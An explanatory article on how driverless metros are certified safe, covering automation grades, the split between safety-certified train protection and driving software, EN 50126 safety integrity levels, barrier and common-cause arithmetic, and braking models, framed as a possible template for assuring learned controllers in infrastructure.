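# Safety certification of driverless metros as a model for assuring learned controllers in infrastructure

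## What keeps a driverless metro safe without a driver?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In the most automated form, called unattended train operation, trains in normal service have no staff on board. Software drives the trains, stops them at platforms and works the doors, while people in a control centre monitor the line. Cities have run metros like this for more than forty years. Most of the safety comes from simpler equipment, separate from the driving software, that can stop the train whatever the software does, and from a track that people cannot wander onto.

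*Railway applications* (2013), a guide from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines metros as lines with their own right of way, physically separated from road and pedestrian traffic so that nobody can get in by accident. A tram driver may share the street, drive by sight and keep clear of whatever is ahead. Driving by sight does not work for a fast, heavy train in a tunnel, so even metros with drivers depend on signalling to keep trains apart.

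### The grades of automation

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the international standards for this equipment, classifies metros by grade of automation (GoA). Its current definition bases the grade on how certain basic functions of train operation are divided between staff and system (IEC, 2025). The grades run from GoA0, where a driver proceeds on sight and no system has to supervise, to GoA4, unattended train operation. The table follows the allocation in the previous edition of the standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2014).

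| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a safe route and keep trains apart | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff, with partial supervision by the system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | System | System | System |
| Watch for obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Work the doors, prevent injuries at the platform edge, check that the train may start | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
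| Put the train into and out of service, monitor its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

At GoA1 the driver still does what most people think of as driving: accelerating, braking, looking out of the front window. At GoA2 the accelerator and brake pass to the system. The driver stays in the front cab to watch the track and stop the train if something is wrong, and staff remain responsible for a safe departure. GoA3 empties the front cab, so the lookout has to pass to the system too, though a member of staff still rides on the train. At GoA4 that person leaves as well, and with them go the doors, the platform edge, the decision that the train may start, and the chores of bringing a train into service and noticing that it has developed a fault. (Where the table has "staff", a line may install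 equipment to do the job anyway. Plenty of GoA2 trains open their own doors.)

At GoA1, the system already handles routes and train separation, while a driver still controls acceleration. A metro that moves up through the grades therefore has much of its protection in place before it removes the driver. Software takes over driving before it takes over watching the track, which has proved harder to automate.

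### From one station to the next

A GoA4 train gets its instructions from the control centre, where a computer holds the timetable and staff handle events the timetable doesn't cover. The IEC calls such an instruction a "mission". It specifies where the train starts, where it goes and which stations it stops at. The IEC classes missions as non-safety-related. A wrong mission takes passengers to the wrong terminus, but it should not be able to put them in front of another train.

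A train needs a route, and the control centre can only request one. The request goes to the interlocking, the safety-certified logic that blocks any combination of points, signals and routes that could bring trains into conflict. (Points are the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another.) If the requested route conflicts with one that another train is using, the interlocking rejects the request, whether it came from a computer or a person. If the route is clear, the interlocking locks the points in position.

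The train then receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a specific location, typically some way short of the train ahead. Automatic train protection (ATP), safety-certified equipment on the train and beside the track, supervises the train's speed and distance. The 2025 IEC standard covers lines where trains report their own positions and exchange data with the trackside continuously, so the authority can move forward as the train ahead does. The ATP calculates the highest speed at which the train could still stop before the end of its authority. It uses a deliberately conservative "safe braking model", which allows for a combination of worst-case conditions and equipment failures.

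The automatic train operation (ATO), the driving software, can now start the departure. It closes the train doors and the platform doors, the screens or gates along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them. The protection equipment withholds traction until it confirms that the doors are shut. Then the ATO accelerates, holds a speed somewhat below the limit, and brakes so that the train's doors line up with those on the next platform. Passengers experience how well it does this as good or bad driving. In the Xinhua news agency article *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, the reporters 毛 and 包 (2026) describe riding the new GoA4 line in Tianjin and noticing hardly any sway, even standing up.

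Throughout the run, the ATP compares the train's measured speed with the limit. It does not intervene as long as the ATO keeps the train under that limit. If the ATO brakes too late, the ATP applies the emergency brake. The transport authority and the manufacturer have agreed on this brake's stopping performance in advance. At the next platform, the ATP allows the doors to open once the train has stopped in the right place, and the ATO opens them.

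### Driving and restricting

The ATO and the ATP both act on the train's speed, and the IEC uses this case to distinguish two kinds of control. It classifies commanding acceleration or braking to hold a set speed, within a margin, as non-safety-related control, and commanding the emergency brake because the train has exceeded its speed limit as safety-related control.

The ATP and the interlocking together form the protection layer, the independent equipment that can override the controller. This layer can refuse a route, shorten a movement authority, withhold traction or brake the train, but it cannot make the train go faster than the ATO commands. None of its functions depend on the timetable. The ATO can command any movement within the protection layer's limits but cannot widen them.

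This makes the protection layer's job small. It needs data on where the trains are, how fast they are going, how the points are set and whether the doors are shut, and it has only a few possible responses. Engineers can list everything it must never allow and check the equipment against that list. The ATO's job is much messier because it has to handle comfort, energy use, punctuality and wet rails on the open sections. Its developers can tune it for each line with far less formal process, because a tuning mistake should cause an emergency stop at worst. Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. The protection layer is normally graded SIL 4, and the ATO is at or near the bottom of the scale.

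An emergency stop is an acceptable response only because a stationary train is usually harmless. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that the system can enter and stay in without harm. Equipment is fail-safe if it is designed so that a failure leads to the safe state. For example, a train that loses contact with the trackside receives no new movement authority, so it brakes before the end of the old one and waits, without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

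The qualifier "in most circumstances" is needed because a train on fire in a tunnel should usually keep going to the next station, where people can get out. The IEC vocabulary defines a "zone of protection", where no train may run after an incident, but exempts trains that have to leave the zone because of an identified hazard. It also defines "safe places" for evacuation, and its first example is a station. Still, stopping is the right response to nearly everything that can go wrong with the driving, and a metro train can stop within a few hundred metres anywhere on the line.

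### Replacing the driver's lookout

The protection layer uses data about trains, points, routes and doors. That data does not include a person who has fallen onto the track, so the ATP would let the train proceed if it had a valid movement authority and was within the speed limit. At GoA1 and GoA2, the driver watches for people on the track.

IEC 62267, *Railway applications* (2009), covers only the safety requirements that compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant. It goes through the functions that staff perform on a conventional line, identifies the hazardous situations that arise when staff no longer perform them, and lists possible safeguards against each. When no driver is watching the track, the hazards fall into two groups, collisions with obstacles and collisions with people.

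Many of the safeguards for the track keep people and objects off it. They include a segregated track, physical barriers alongside it and beside bridges, access-controlled doors at the platform ends, and rules for public works near the line. Others detect anything that gets onto the track, using intrusion detectors along it and where the platform track meets the tunnel, or obstacle detectors at the trackside or on the train. Station platforms can be either enclosed or left open with a detection system.

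The railway authority, in agreement with the safety regulator, decides which risks are tolerable on a particular line, so IEC does not require a safeguard for every hazard on the list. The authority must base this decision on a risk analysis of that line. The list is a minimum, and local conditions can add hazards to it. In the European edition of IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the standard for this analysis is EN 50126.

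A closed track simplifies the driver's job as well as relocating it. A driver has to tell a plastic bag from a child at a distance and in poor light. Very little should ever be on a closed track, so the equipment can treat almost any intrusion as a reason to stop and rarely needs to identify it. This removes most of the perception problem, and fairly simple detectors can handle the rest. However, the solution only works where the track is fenced. IEC 62267 covers trains on an exclusive track and excludes intercity and main-line services, which run partly through open country.

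### Where unattended metros run

Metro automation began in 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport. In 2000, 13 urban areas had a GoA4 line. By the end of 2023, 60 did. Their GoA4 lines totalled 2,279 km, about 11% of the world's metro length, after growing by 75% in three years.

Much of the growth since then has been in China. 毛 and 包, citing the China Association of Metros, report that on 30 June 2026 the country had 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities. These lines totalled 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km ran at GoA4. Some recent world totals therefore look too low. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by an arm of the Paris operator, gives a little over 2,300 km worldwide and only 1,000 km for China. Replacing that 1,000 km with the Chinese association's figure raises the world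 total to roughly 3,300 km, provided the two counts define a metro similarly.

ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reports that almost every American transit system still requires an operator on board. Honolulu is the main exception, with an elevated driverless line that will stretch 19 miles when complete. Los Angeles has an environmental review under way for a fully automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. In April 2026, Washington's Metro board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion that might let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033.

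The Washington plan illustrates that the driver's safety role is the expensive part to replace. Metro restored ATO on the Red Line in 2024 after about fifteen years without it, so trains there already drive themselves with an operator aboard. The new money is for safety features, including barriers that keep passengers off the track. Randy Clarke, who runs the system, expects to still need workers to maintain the track and respond to emergencies.

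### Could the driving software be learned?

The ATO on these lines is usually conventional software, with responses that engineers chose and wrote down. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or by trial and error, and it may be frozen before use or keep learning in service. Driving style affects punctuality, wear and energy costs. In RATP Dev's study, a sales director at Siemens Mobility, which supplies automated metros, puts the energy savings from automation at around 15–20%. A controller that learned the characteristics of a particular line might save more. However, reading through the design is a large part of how engineers certify safety software, and nobody can read through a large neural network and establish what it will do in every situation.

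AI on a train can mean a learned controller that drives or a learned component that perceives, and the metro arrangement helps only with the first. A learned controller that drives takes the place of the ATO and sends commands to accelerate and brake. If it commands too much speed, the ATP brakes the train, as it would with conventional software. A learned component that perceives, such as a camera system that decides whether the shape ahead is a person, takes over the driver's lookout. If it misses the person, the train is still within its speed limit and its route is still locked, so no other equipment intervenes unless the line has a separate detector. Anyone who relies on such a component for the lookout has made it part of the protection and has to show that it can be trusted in that role.

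Learned control looks more promising for the driving. Metro designers assume that the driving software, the ATO, may issue a wrong command at any moment, and they build the protection layer so that passengers survive it. If the driving software need not be trusted, a learned controller might be usable, first on a train and then in a power grid, a waterworks, an industrial plant or a cooling system.

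## How does EN 50126 turn a hazard into a safety integrity level?

EN 50126, the European railway standard for reliability and safety, gives metro suppliers a procedure for deciding how strictly they must develop the protection layer and how much less strictly they can develop the driving software. Engineers list the hazards, judge how bad the resulting accidents could be, and set the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour for each function that could cause one. A function is allowed a higher rate if independent equipment would usually prevent the accident. The final rate, called the tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), which in turn determines how strictly the supplier must develop the function.

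The arithmetic is easy, but showing that the other equipment is independent is much harder. The rate also covers only some of the ways equipment can fail.

### What each standard covers

EN 50126 has two parts. EN 50126-1 describes the life cycle of a railway system, from concept to decommissioning. *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) covers risk and gives methods for deriving safety requirements, dividing them among subsystems and determining a SIL. Only electronic functions can have a SIL, so a wheel axle has none, however important it is to safety. An international counterpart, IEC 62278-2 (IEC, 2025), has very similar wording.

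EN 50129 applies this approach to electronic signalling equipment, including interlockings and ATP, and specifies the evidence that a supplier must present before a railway accepts the equipment. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software. It replaced EN 50128 (signalling software) and EN 50657 (software on board trains), and includes some guidance on machine learning. EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 are the railway signalling counterpart of EN 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. A supplier that complies with them doesn't have to show compliance with EN 61508.

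The newest standard in the set is CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026). National standards bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. It refers to EN 50716 for software, whereas CENELEC's *EN 50129:2018* (2018) referred to EN 50128. It also updates the requirements on qualification tests, development tools and cybersecurity, but still leaves detailed cybersecurity rules to other standards. The most relevant changes for driving software concern Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. The tables of techniques against faults have a new column for Basic Integrity, and a new clause covers the safety report for functions at that grade, so a supplier can no longer treat them as nearly exempt from the standard.

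### From system definition to decommissioning

A project starts by defining the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets the EU's common safety method for assessing railway risks, requires this definition to include the system's purpose, its functions, its boundary, the other systems it connects to, its environment, existing safety measures and the assumptions that limit the analysis. The assumptions deserve the most attention because every later step relies on them. For example, if the definition assumes a fenced track, nobody will later analyse what happens when a dog gets onto it.

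A team with wide-ranging expertise then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard log. Each entry records the hazard, what the team decided to do about it and whether anyone has done it. In phase 4 of the EN 50126-1 life cycle, the engineers derive requirements for the whole system from these hazards. In phase 5 they choose an architecture and divide the requirements among its parts. Normally the railway sets the tolerable rate for each hazard and the supplier works out how to meet it. After design, manufacture and integration, engineers validate the finished system by checking it against its requirements.

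By phase 10, acceptance, the supplier needs a safety case. CENELEC's 2024 draft of the new edition defines this as the documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. The central part of the safety case is a technical safety report, which explains why the design is safe and how it behaves when components fail. The supplier also documents how it managed quality and safety during development.

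A manufacturer can write a generic safety case for an interlocking product and reuse it on many lines. Each line then needs its own specific case, which covers that line's track layout and data and must meet any conditions attached to the generic one. A typical condition might be that maintenance staff test a unit at a certain interval. If they don't, the product's safety case no longer supports the line's. CENELEC wants authorities in different countries to accept each other's approvals of generic products and applications, but doesn't extend this aim to approvals of specific lines.

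An independent assessor examines all of this. Under the EU method, the "proposer", usually the railway or manufacturer making the change, appoints an assessment body as early as practical. The assessors study the change, evaluate the processes for managing safety and quality, check whether the project team followed them, and write a report. They may work for the proposer's own organisation, provided they are independent and competent. They cannot dictate which permitted way of accepting a risk the proposer uses. The proposer may disagree with their conclusions but must justify the disagreement in writing. At the end, the proposer signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control, and so remains responsible for the system.

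The life cycle continues through operation, maintenance, monitoring, modification and decommissioning. Engineers therefore have to keep the safety case valid for as long as the equipment runs, which can be decades for signalling.

### Three ways to accept a risk

The EU method applies in full when a change to the railway is significant. The proposer judges this by the consequences of failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. The proposer must also count recent smaller changes to the same system, so that nobody can avoid the full method by splitting a large change into small ones.

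The EU method is law for main-line railways, but the European Commission excluded systems outside EU railway safety law, which generally means metros. Metro projects follow EN 50126 without the EU method. Even on the main line, suppliers tend to follow EN 50126, while the railway companies they sell to must apply the EU method, according to *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, a comparison by the consultancy Risktec. The reasoning is similar in both, but the EU text is more explicit about when a risk is acceptable and gives the proposer three options.

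One way to show that a risk is acceptable is to apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when people apply it correctly. The rules must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry, or the proposer has to justify them to the assessor. If a code of practice covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. Engineers handle most familiar problems this way.

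The proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system that has an acceptable safety record. The reference system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

If neither applies, the proposer estimates the risk explicitly, in numbers, words or both, and compares it with a criterion. The European Commission notes that railways often use this option for complex or innovative changes.

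Driverless trains on main lines show why. In an EU research project, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, looked for ways to accept the risks of such trains. They could use the specification of the European train protection system as a code of practice against overspeed, but most codes of practice assumed a driver in the cab, and it was often unclear whether they would suffice without one. No reference system fitted any of the hazards, because even unattended metros, the closest candidates, differed too much in operation and environment. So the team estimated most of the risks explicitly. A learned controller would have the same difficulty, since few recognised rules cover it and few comparable controllers have a long service record.

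### From severity to a rate to a SIL

The EU method provides two design targets for explicit estimation. The stricter one, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per operating hour, applies where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several. The other, 10⁻⁷ per hour, applies to critical accidents, which typically affect a very small number of people and kill at least one. Once the proposer has shown that a function meets its target and the accompanying conditions on development and integration into the railway, nobody can use the method to demand a lower risk. A member state can still demand one through a national rule if it needs to preserve its existing level of safety.

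"Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the EU's railway agency, explains how to choose between the targets. A "very small number" of people is typically no more than five. Engineers should consider what could credibly happen, without assuming good luck or far-fetched worst cases. A derailment, for example, counts as catastrophic because it could plausibly kill many people, even though many derailments kill nobody. A door that opens by mistake counts as critical because it could plausibly kill somebody, though it usually hurts no one.

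Suppose a metro has 100 trains that each run 18 hours a day, for a total of about 657,000 hours a year. If a function on each train fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet should have one such failure in about 1,500 years. The table gives the SIL for each range of TFFR, as Foreste and colleagues list them, and what the range would mean for this fleet.

| TFFR (dangerous failures per hour) | Grade | Average time between failures across 100 trains |
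|---|---|---|
| From 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 150 to 1,500 years |
| From 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 15 to 150 years |
| From 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 18 months to 15 years |
| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 8 weeks to 18 months |
| 10⁻⁵ and above | Basic Integrity | 8 weeks or less |

Each range includes its lower limit, so a function with a target of exactly 10⁻⁷ is SIL 2. At the bottom of the scale, a Basic Integrity function could fail dangerously several times a year on this fleet without breaching any limit, which is tolerable only if something else reliably catches the failures.

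Each target applies to a single function. A railway with fifty functions that each just meet 10⁻⁹ would have a combined rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The European Commission explicitly rules out using the figures as targets for a country's whole railway.

### What a barrier is worth

If a failure doesn't lead directly to an accident, the proposer may use a looser target, provided it can show that "barriers" keep the overall level of safety the same. A barrier is a technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that makes the hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. For example, ATP is a barrier against bad driving by the ATO.

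Take a function whose dangerous failure could derail a full train. Its target starts at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which makes it SIL 4. Now add a separate device that notices the failure and stops the train, and assume that this device fails once in every 100 times it has to act. An accident now requires both failures. The function can fail 100 times as often as before, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the accident rate is still

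10⁻⁷ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The function has dropped from SIL 4 to SIL 2. This can save the supplier a great deal of time and money, but it depends on proving that the barrier is reliable. A better barrier, one that fails only once in 10,000 times, would bring the function's target to 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is Basic Integrity. This is, in outline, how a metro can combine a SIL 4 protection layer with driving software that needs only Basic Integrity.

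Jovicic allows this credit only if the railway put the barrier there on purpose, names somebody responsible for it, and monitors whether it works as well as the analysis assumed. The barrier should generally be present all the time. If it isn't, the system has to reach the required level of safety without it. Sensible behaviour by staff or passengers doesn't count unless it is in a documented procedure.

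The figure of "once in 100 times" also depends on maintenance, because a barrier can break long before anyone needs it. Jovicic works through a case with a hot box detector, a sensor on the train that warns the driver when an axle bearing overheats. He assumes that a bearing overheats once in 100,000 operating hours and that staff test the detector every 300 hours. A detector failure then stays hidden for 150 hours on average. If the detector fails at 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance that it is already broken when a bearing overheats is about

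6 × 10⁻⁷ × 150 = 9 × 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying by the overheating rate of 10⁻⁵ gives 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected overheatings per hour, just inside the target of 10⁻⁹. If staff tested the detector half as often, it would miss the target, so the safety argument depends on the test interval as well as the electronics.

### When one cause disables both

These multiplications are valid only if the barrier and the function fail independently. In a common cause failure, they fail together because of a single cause. This could be a power supply fault, a lightning strike, a flooded equipment room or a maintenance team making the same mistake on both units. If the ATO and the ATP took their speed from the same wheel sensor, a wheel that slid under braking would give both a wrong speed.

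Return to the function with a barrier that fails once in 100 times, and suppose that in 10% of the cases where the function fails, the same cause has also disabled the barrier. In the other 90% the barrier still fails once in 100 times. The chance that the barrier is no help is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The credit for the barrier is 1 divided by this, or about 9, down from 100. The function's target tightens from 10⁻⁷ to about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which makes it SIL 4 again. The supplier still has to develop the function to the highest level, even though the railway has paid for a barrier.

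| Share of function failures that also disable the barrier | Credit for the barrier | Target for the function (per hour) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

Improving the barrier itself doesn't help much once the shared causes dominate, so engineers can make progress only by removing those causes. If the barrier failed only once in 1,000 times and the shared 10% remained, the credit would rise from 9.2 to 9.9. Even if the barrier never failed by itself, the credit would be only 10.

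Doubling up equipment has the same limit. Jovicic calculates that with two hot box detectors instead of one, each could fail 100 times as often, at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with the same 300-hour tests. This assumes that the two fail independently, but he points out that physically separate detectors can still drift in the same way under the same electromagnetic interference, weather or power supply fluctuations. On his figures, if one in ten detector failures disabled both, overheating would go undetected at roughly ten times the target rate.

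His remedy is to use temperature sensors of different technologies, from different suppliers or at least from different manufacturing batches. Different batches offer weaker protection because they share a design, and therefore any mistake in it, although they are unlikely to share a soldering defect.

The shared fraction in a given system is hard to estimate because common cause failures in good equipment are rare, so there is little data on them. Engineers mostly argue from the design, pointing to separate power, sensors, software and teams. Foreste and colleagues assume that their barriers are fully independent of the driving functions. That is a reasonable starting point, but the table shows how much the result depends on it. Anyone claiming credit for a barrier has to demonstrate its independence on the actual train.

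### Failures without a rate

Random failures happen when components wear out, corrode or burn out at unpredictable moments. Engineers can measure how often each type of relay or processor fails and combine the figures to calculate a failure rate for the whole function. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance, and it happens whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing a unit fixes a random fault but not a systematic one, because the new unit has the same mistake.

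Software doesn't wear out, so all of its failures are systematic. For example, an interlocking program might give the wrong answer whenever two particular routes are requested within the same tenth of a second. The timetable determines whether that happens once a week or once a century. An engineer who knew about the mistake could estimate how often it would cause a failure, but would fix it instead. Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for mistakes they don't know about.

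CENELEC's standards therefore require different evidence for random and systematic failures. According to Jovicic, a supplier has to show that it meets the numerical target only for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, it has to use the methods that the standards prescribe for the SIL in question. For software, these include rules for specification, design, coding, review and testing, which become more demanding as the SIL rises. The rules on who may check whose work also become stricter, and the same person can't both write and evaluate SIL 4 software.

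The SIL connects a numerical target to the strictness of the development process. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour leads to SIL 4, which requires both hardware that meets that rate and a correspondingly strict development process. This is why Jovicic calls the targets "semi-quantitative".

One objection is that nobody has shown that software written by SIL 4 methods fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours, or that SIL 2 methods produce software a hundred times worse. EN 50129, as Jovicic quotes it, makes no such claim. It groups methods that, when used effectively, "are considered to provide an appropriate level of confidence", which is a statement about expert judgement. For software, SIL 4 is therefore a convention about effort and not a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

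Testing can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour either. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The imaginary fleet of 100 trains would take around 4,600 years to accumulate them. A hundred such fleets, running identical software under comparable conditions, would still need 46 years, and any significant change to the software would call the earlier hours into question.

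The problem also affects the arithmetic for barriers. If a function and its barrier both contain design mistakes, the chance that they fail together depends on whether the same situation triggers both mistakes, so engineers can't look up a figure such as 1 in 100. Two teams working from the same faulty specification may well build the same error into both systems. The usual defence is diversity, which means achieving the same objective in two different ways. For example, the barrier might measure something that the main function doesn't use. Diversity makes shared mistakes less likely, but nobody can say by exactly how much.

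The objection is correct that 10⁻⁹ shouldn't be quoted as the proven failure rate of a piece of software. The methods are still useful because they target known sources of error, such as ambiguous requirements, untested branches of code and designers who check their own work. The alternatives are also worse. For example, a supplier assessed only on the hardware figure could meet a target of 10⁻⁹ with excellent processors running a badly specified program.

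The methods justify the most confidence when the supplier applies them to a small, stable function such as the ATP's speed check, where reviewers can go through every line. They justify much less for a program as messy as the ATO, even if its developers followed every rule.

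## How do interlocking and train protection make failures end in a stop?

The interlocking and automatic train protection (ATP) both use logic simple enough to write out. The interlocking checks a short list of yes-or-no conditions before it lets a train into a route, and if any condition is not met, the train stays where it is. The ATP calculates how far the train could travel before stopping, using pessimistic assumptions, and brakes while there is still enough room to stop. Both run on computers that default to stopping trains when they detect their own errors. Some suppliers also prove mathematically that the programs meet their specification.

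### Two routes over the same points

Namêche, a small Belgian station, has 14 routes, seven sets of points and seven track circuits, which detect trains by passing a current through the rails. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes two of these routes that must never be set at the same time. One runs from signal CM to track 044 and the other from signal KM to track 045, and they share three track sections and four sets of points.

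Suppose the control centre requests the route from CM first. The interlocking checks that

- the route is not already set,
- all six sets of points on it are free to move to the positions it needs, and
- no other route holds the locks on those points.

If all of this is true, the interlocking marks the route as set, commands the points to move and takes the locks. A request for the route from KM now fails because it needs some of the same locks. Nothing moves in response, and the control centre has to request the route again later.

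The first train can't go yet either. Points can jam, so the interlocking compares the position it commanded with the position the points report. It also checks that every track circuit on the route is clear, and only then turns signal CM green. On a line without signals, it lets the train's movement authority extend through the route instead. *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) gives the rule in logic for any track layout. In words, a signal may show "proceed" only if the route is locked, no conflicting route is locked, all the points are in the right position and the whole route is free of trains.

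Signal CM returns to red as soon as the train passes it. The points stay locked under the train, and the interlocking frees each section only after the train has left it and the section before it is already free. Without this order, a track circuit that briefly showed "clear" under the train could release the points. Once the train has cleared the shared sections, the interlocking can lock them for the route from KM.

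Cancelling a route is riskier than setting one. If the control centre cancels while a train is 100 m from the signal, the signal turns red but the train may be unable to stop before it. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked, which engineers call approach locking. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) gives the rules for Panthong station in Thailand. Staff there can force a release, but it takes effect four minutes later, by which time the train should have stopped or gone through.

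Some rules also account for a further failure. At Panthong, the route for a train arriving on one track doesn't overlap the route for a train leaving from another. However, if the arriving train ran past the red signal at the end of its route, it could hit the departing train at points 102. The arriving route therefore locks points 102 in a position that the departing route can't use, so the interlocking never sets both routes at the same time.

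All this relies on detecting trains. In a basic track circuit, current flows along one rail, through a relay and back along the other rail. A train's wheels connect the two rails, so the relay loses its current and drops, and the section counts as occupied. A cut wire or a dead power supply also makes the relay drop, so the interlocking keeps trains out of the section even if it is empty. Rust is an exception. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains that wheels on badly rusted rails may not connect them reliably, and a section can then show clear with a train on it. Railways handle this with an operating rule, typically that a train must run over each section at least once a day. If none has, the next train proceeds on sight.

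### The distance a train needs to stop

Dollé (2007), an engineer at Siemens, describes how the company's system sets the end of a train's movement authority, the point that the train must not pass. Each train calculates its own position and radios it to the trackside computers, which keep a map of all the trains and send each one its limit. On open track this limit is normally the rear of the train ahead, and the ATP treats it as a fixed obstacle, even though that train is usually moving away.

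Neither train's position is known exactly. A train typically measures distance by counting wheel turns and corrects the result when it passes a transponder on the track, so the error grows between transponders. The ATP calculates the gap as if its own train were as far forward as it could be and the train ahead were as far back as it could be. If each position could be wrong by 5 m, the usable gap shrinks by 10 m.

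The ATP also has to assume that the train is doing the wrong thing when it orders the emergency brake. In the braking model of the IEEE standard for metros, as Industrial News' *Demystifying the safe braking model* describes it, the first phase is a runaway acceleration. The driving software may be demanding full power, the traction takes a moment to cut out, and the brakes take a moment to build up. For a train at speed *v* that accelerates at *a* for a reaction time *t* and then brakes at *b*, the stopping distance is

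*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*.

If a train travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) keeps accelerating at 1 m/s² during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it covers about 34 m and reaches 85 km/h before the brakes take effect. Braking at the guaranteed rate of 1 m/s² takes another 281 m, for a total of about 316 m. The table builds up this distance from a simpler calculation, then adds further illustrative allowances.

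| Assumption added | Stopping distance from 80 km/h |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 1 m/s² immediately | 247 m |
| 1.5 seconds at constant speed first | 280 m |
| Train accelerates at 1 m/s² during those 1.5 seconds | 316 m |
| True speed is 3% above the measured speed | 333 m |
| Brakes guarantee only 0.9 m/s², to allow for wet rails | 366 m |
| Positions of the two trains are uncertain by 10 m in total | 376 m |

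In service, the ATP uses the equation to calculate the maximum safe speed from the distance left, several times a second. On the assumptions of the 316 m example, a train with 100 m of authority left must stay below about 41 km/h, and with 50 m left, below 26 km/h.

The least certain number is the guaranteed deceleration. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains how Europe's main-line railways set it for their standard train protection, the European Train Control System (ETCS). Engineers start from the deceleration that the train achieves with all its brakes working. They then simulate the effects of worn pads, failed components and so on, to find a lower deceleration that the train will reach with a chosen level of confidence. In ERA's example of a high-speed train, the chance of braking more weakly than this on dry rails in any one emergency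 stop is 10⁻⁹. Reaching that confidence lowers the deceleration by roughly a fifth, and an allowance for wet rails removes about a tenth of what remains.

Together, these margins can roughly double the distance allowed for braking. In another of ERA's examples, a three-coach train at 160 km/h would need about 760 m to stop at its normal emergency braking rate, but the system intervenes about 1,530 m before the stopping point. Thurston (2011) objects in *A Proactive Approach to Train Control* that worst-case distances, which determine how close together trains can run, can be far longer than actual conditions require. Metros accept the loss of capacity because, with worst-case assumptions built into the calculation, the ATP doesn't need to measure actual conditions such as how worn the brake pads are.

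### Computers that can't be trusted to work

The ATP must be able to stop the train even when equipment fails, so designers make the brakes apply unless the ATP keeps an electrical circuit live. A cut cable, a flat battery or a crashed computer breaks the circuit, and springs or stored air then apply the brakes and stop the train.

This protects against a computer that goes silent, but a faulty computer can also keep sending "release the brakes" when it should have stopped the train. One defence is to run the same calculation on several computers and compare the results. With two computers, any disagreement stops the train, which is safe but means that a fault in either one delays passengers. With three, a method called two-out-of-three voting accepts any answer that at least two computers share and disconnects a computer that disagrees. The train then runs on the remaining two and stops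 if they disagree.

The gain in safety is large. Suppose each computer gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 hours and the voter disconnects it within a second. Three pairs are possible and either member of a pair can fail first, so two computers fail within the same second at a rate of

6 × (10⁻⁴)² × 1/3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour,

and even then they would have to give the same wrong answer. This is comfortably inside the SIL 4 range, but only if the faults are independent. If all three run the same program and the program is wrong, the vote is unanimous.

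The other defence uses a single computer that attaches a check to every number. *Monoprocessed Computer Architecture For Safety Critical Applications* argues that one processor with a simpler watchdog can be cheaper and more reliable than two or three. The most important version for metros is the coded processor, which a French consortium developed in the 1980s for line A of the RER, Paris's regional express network.

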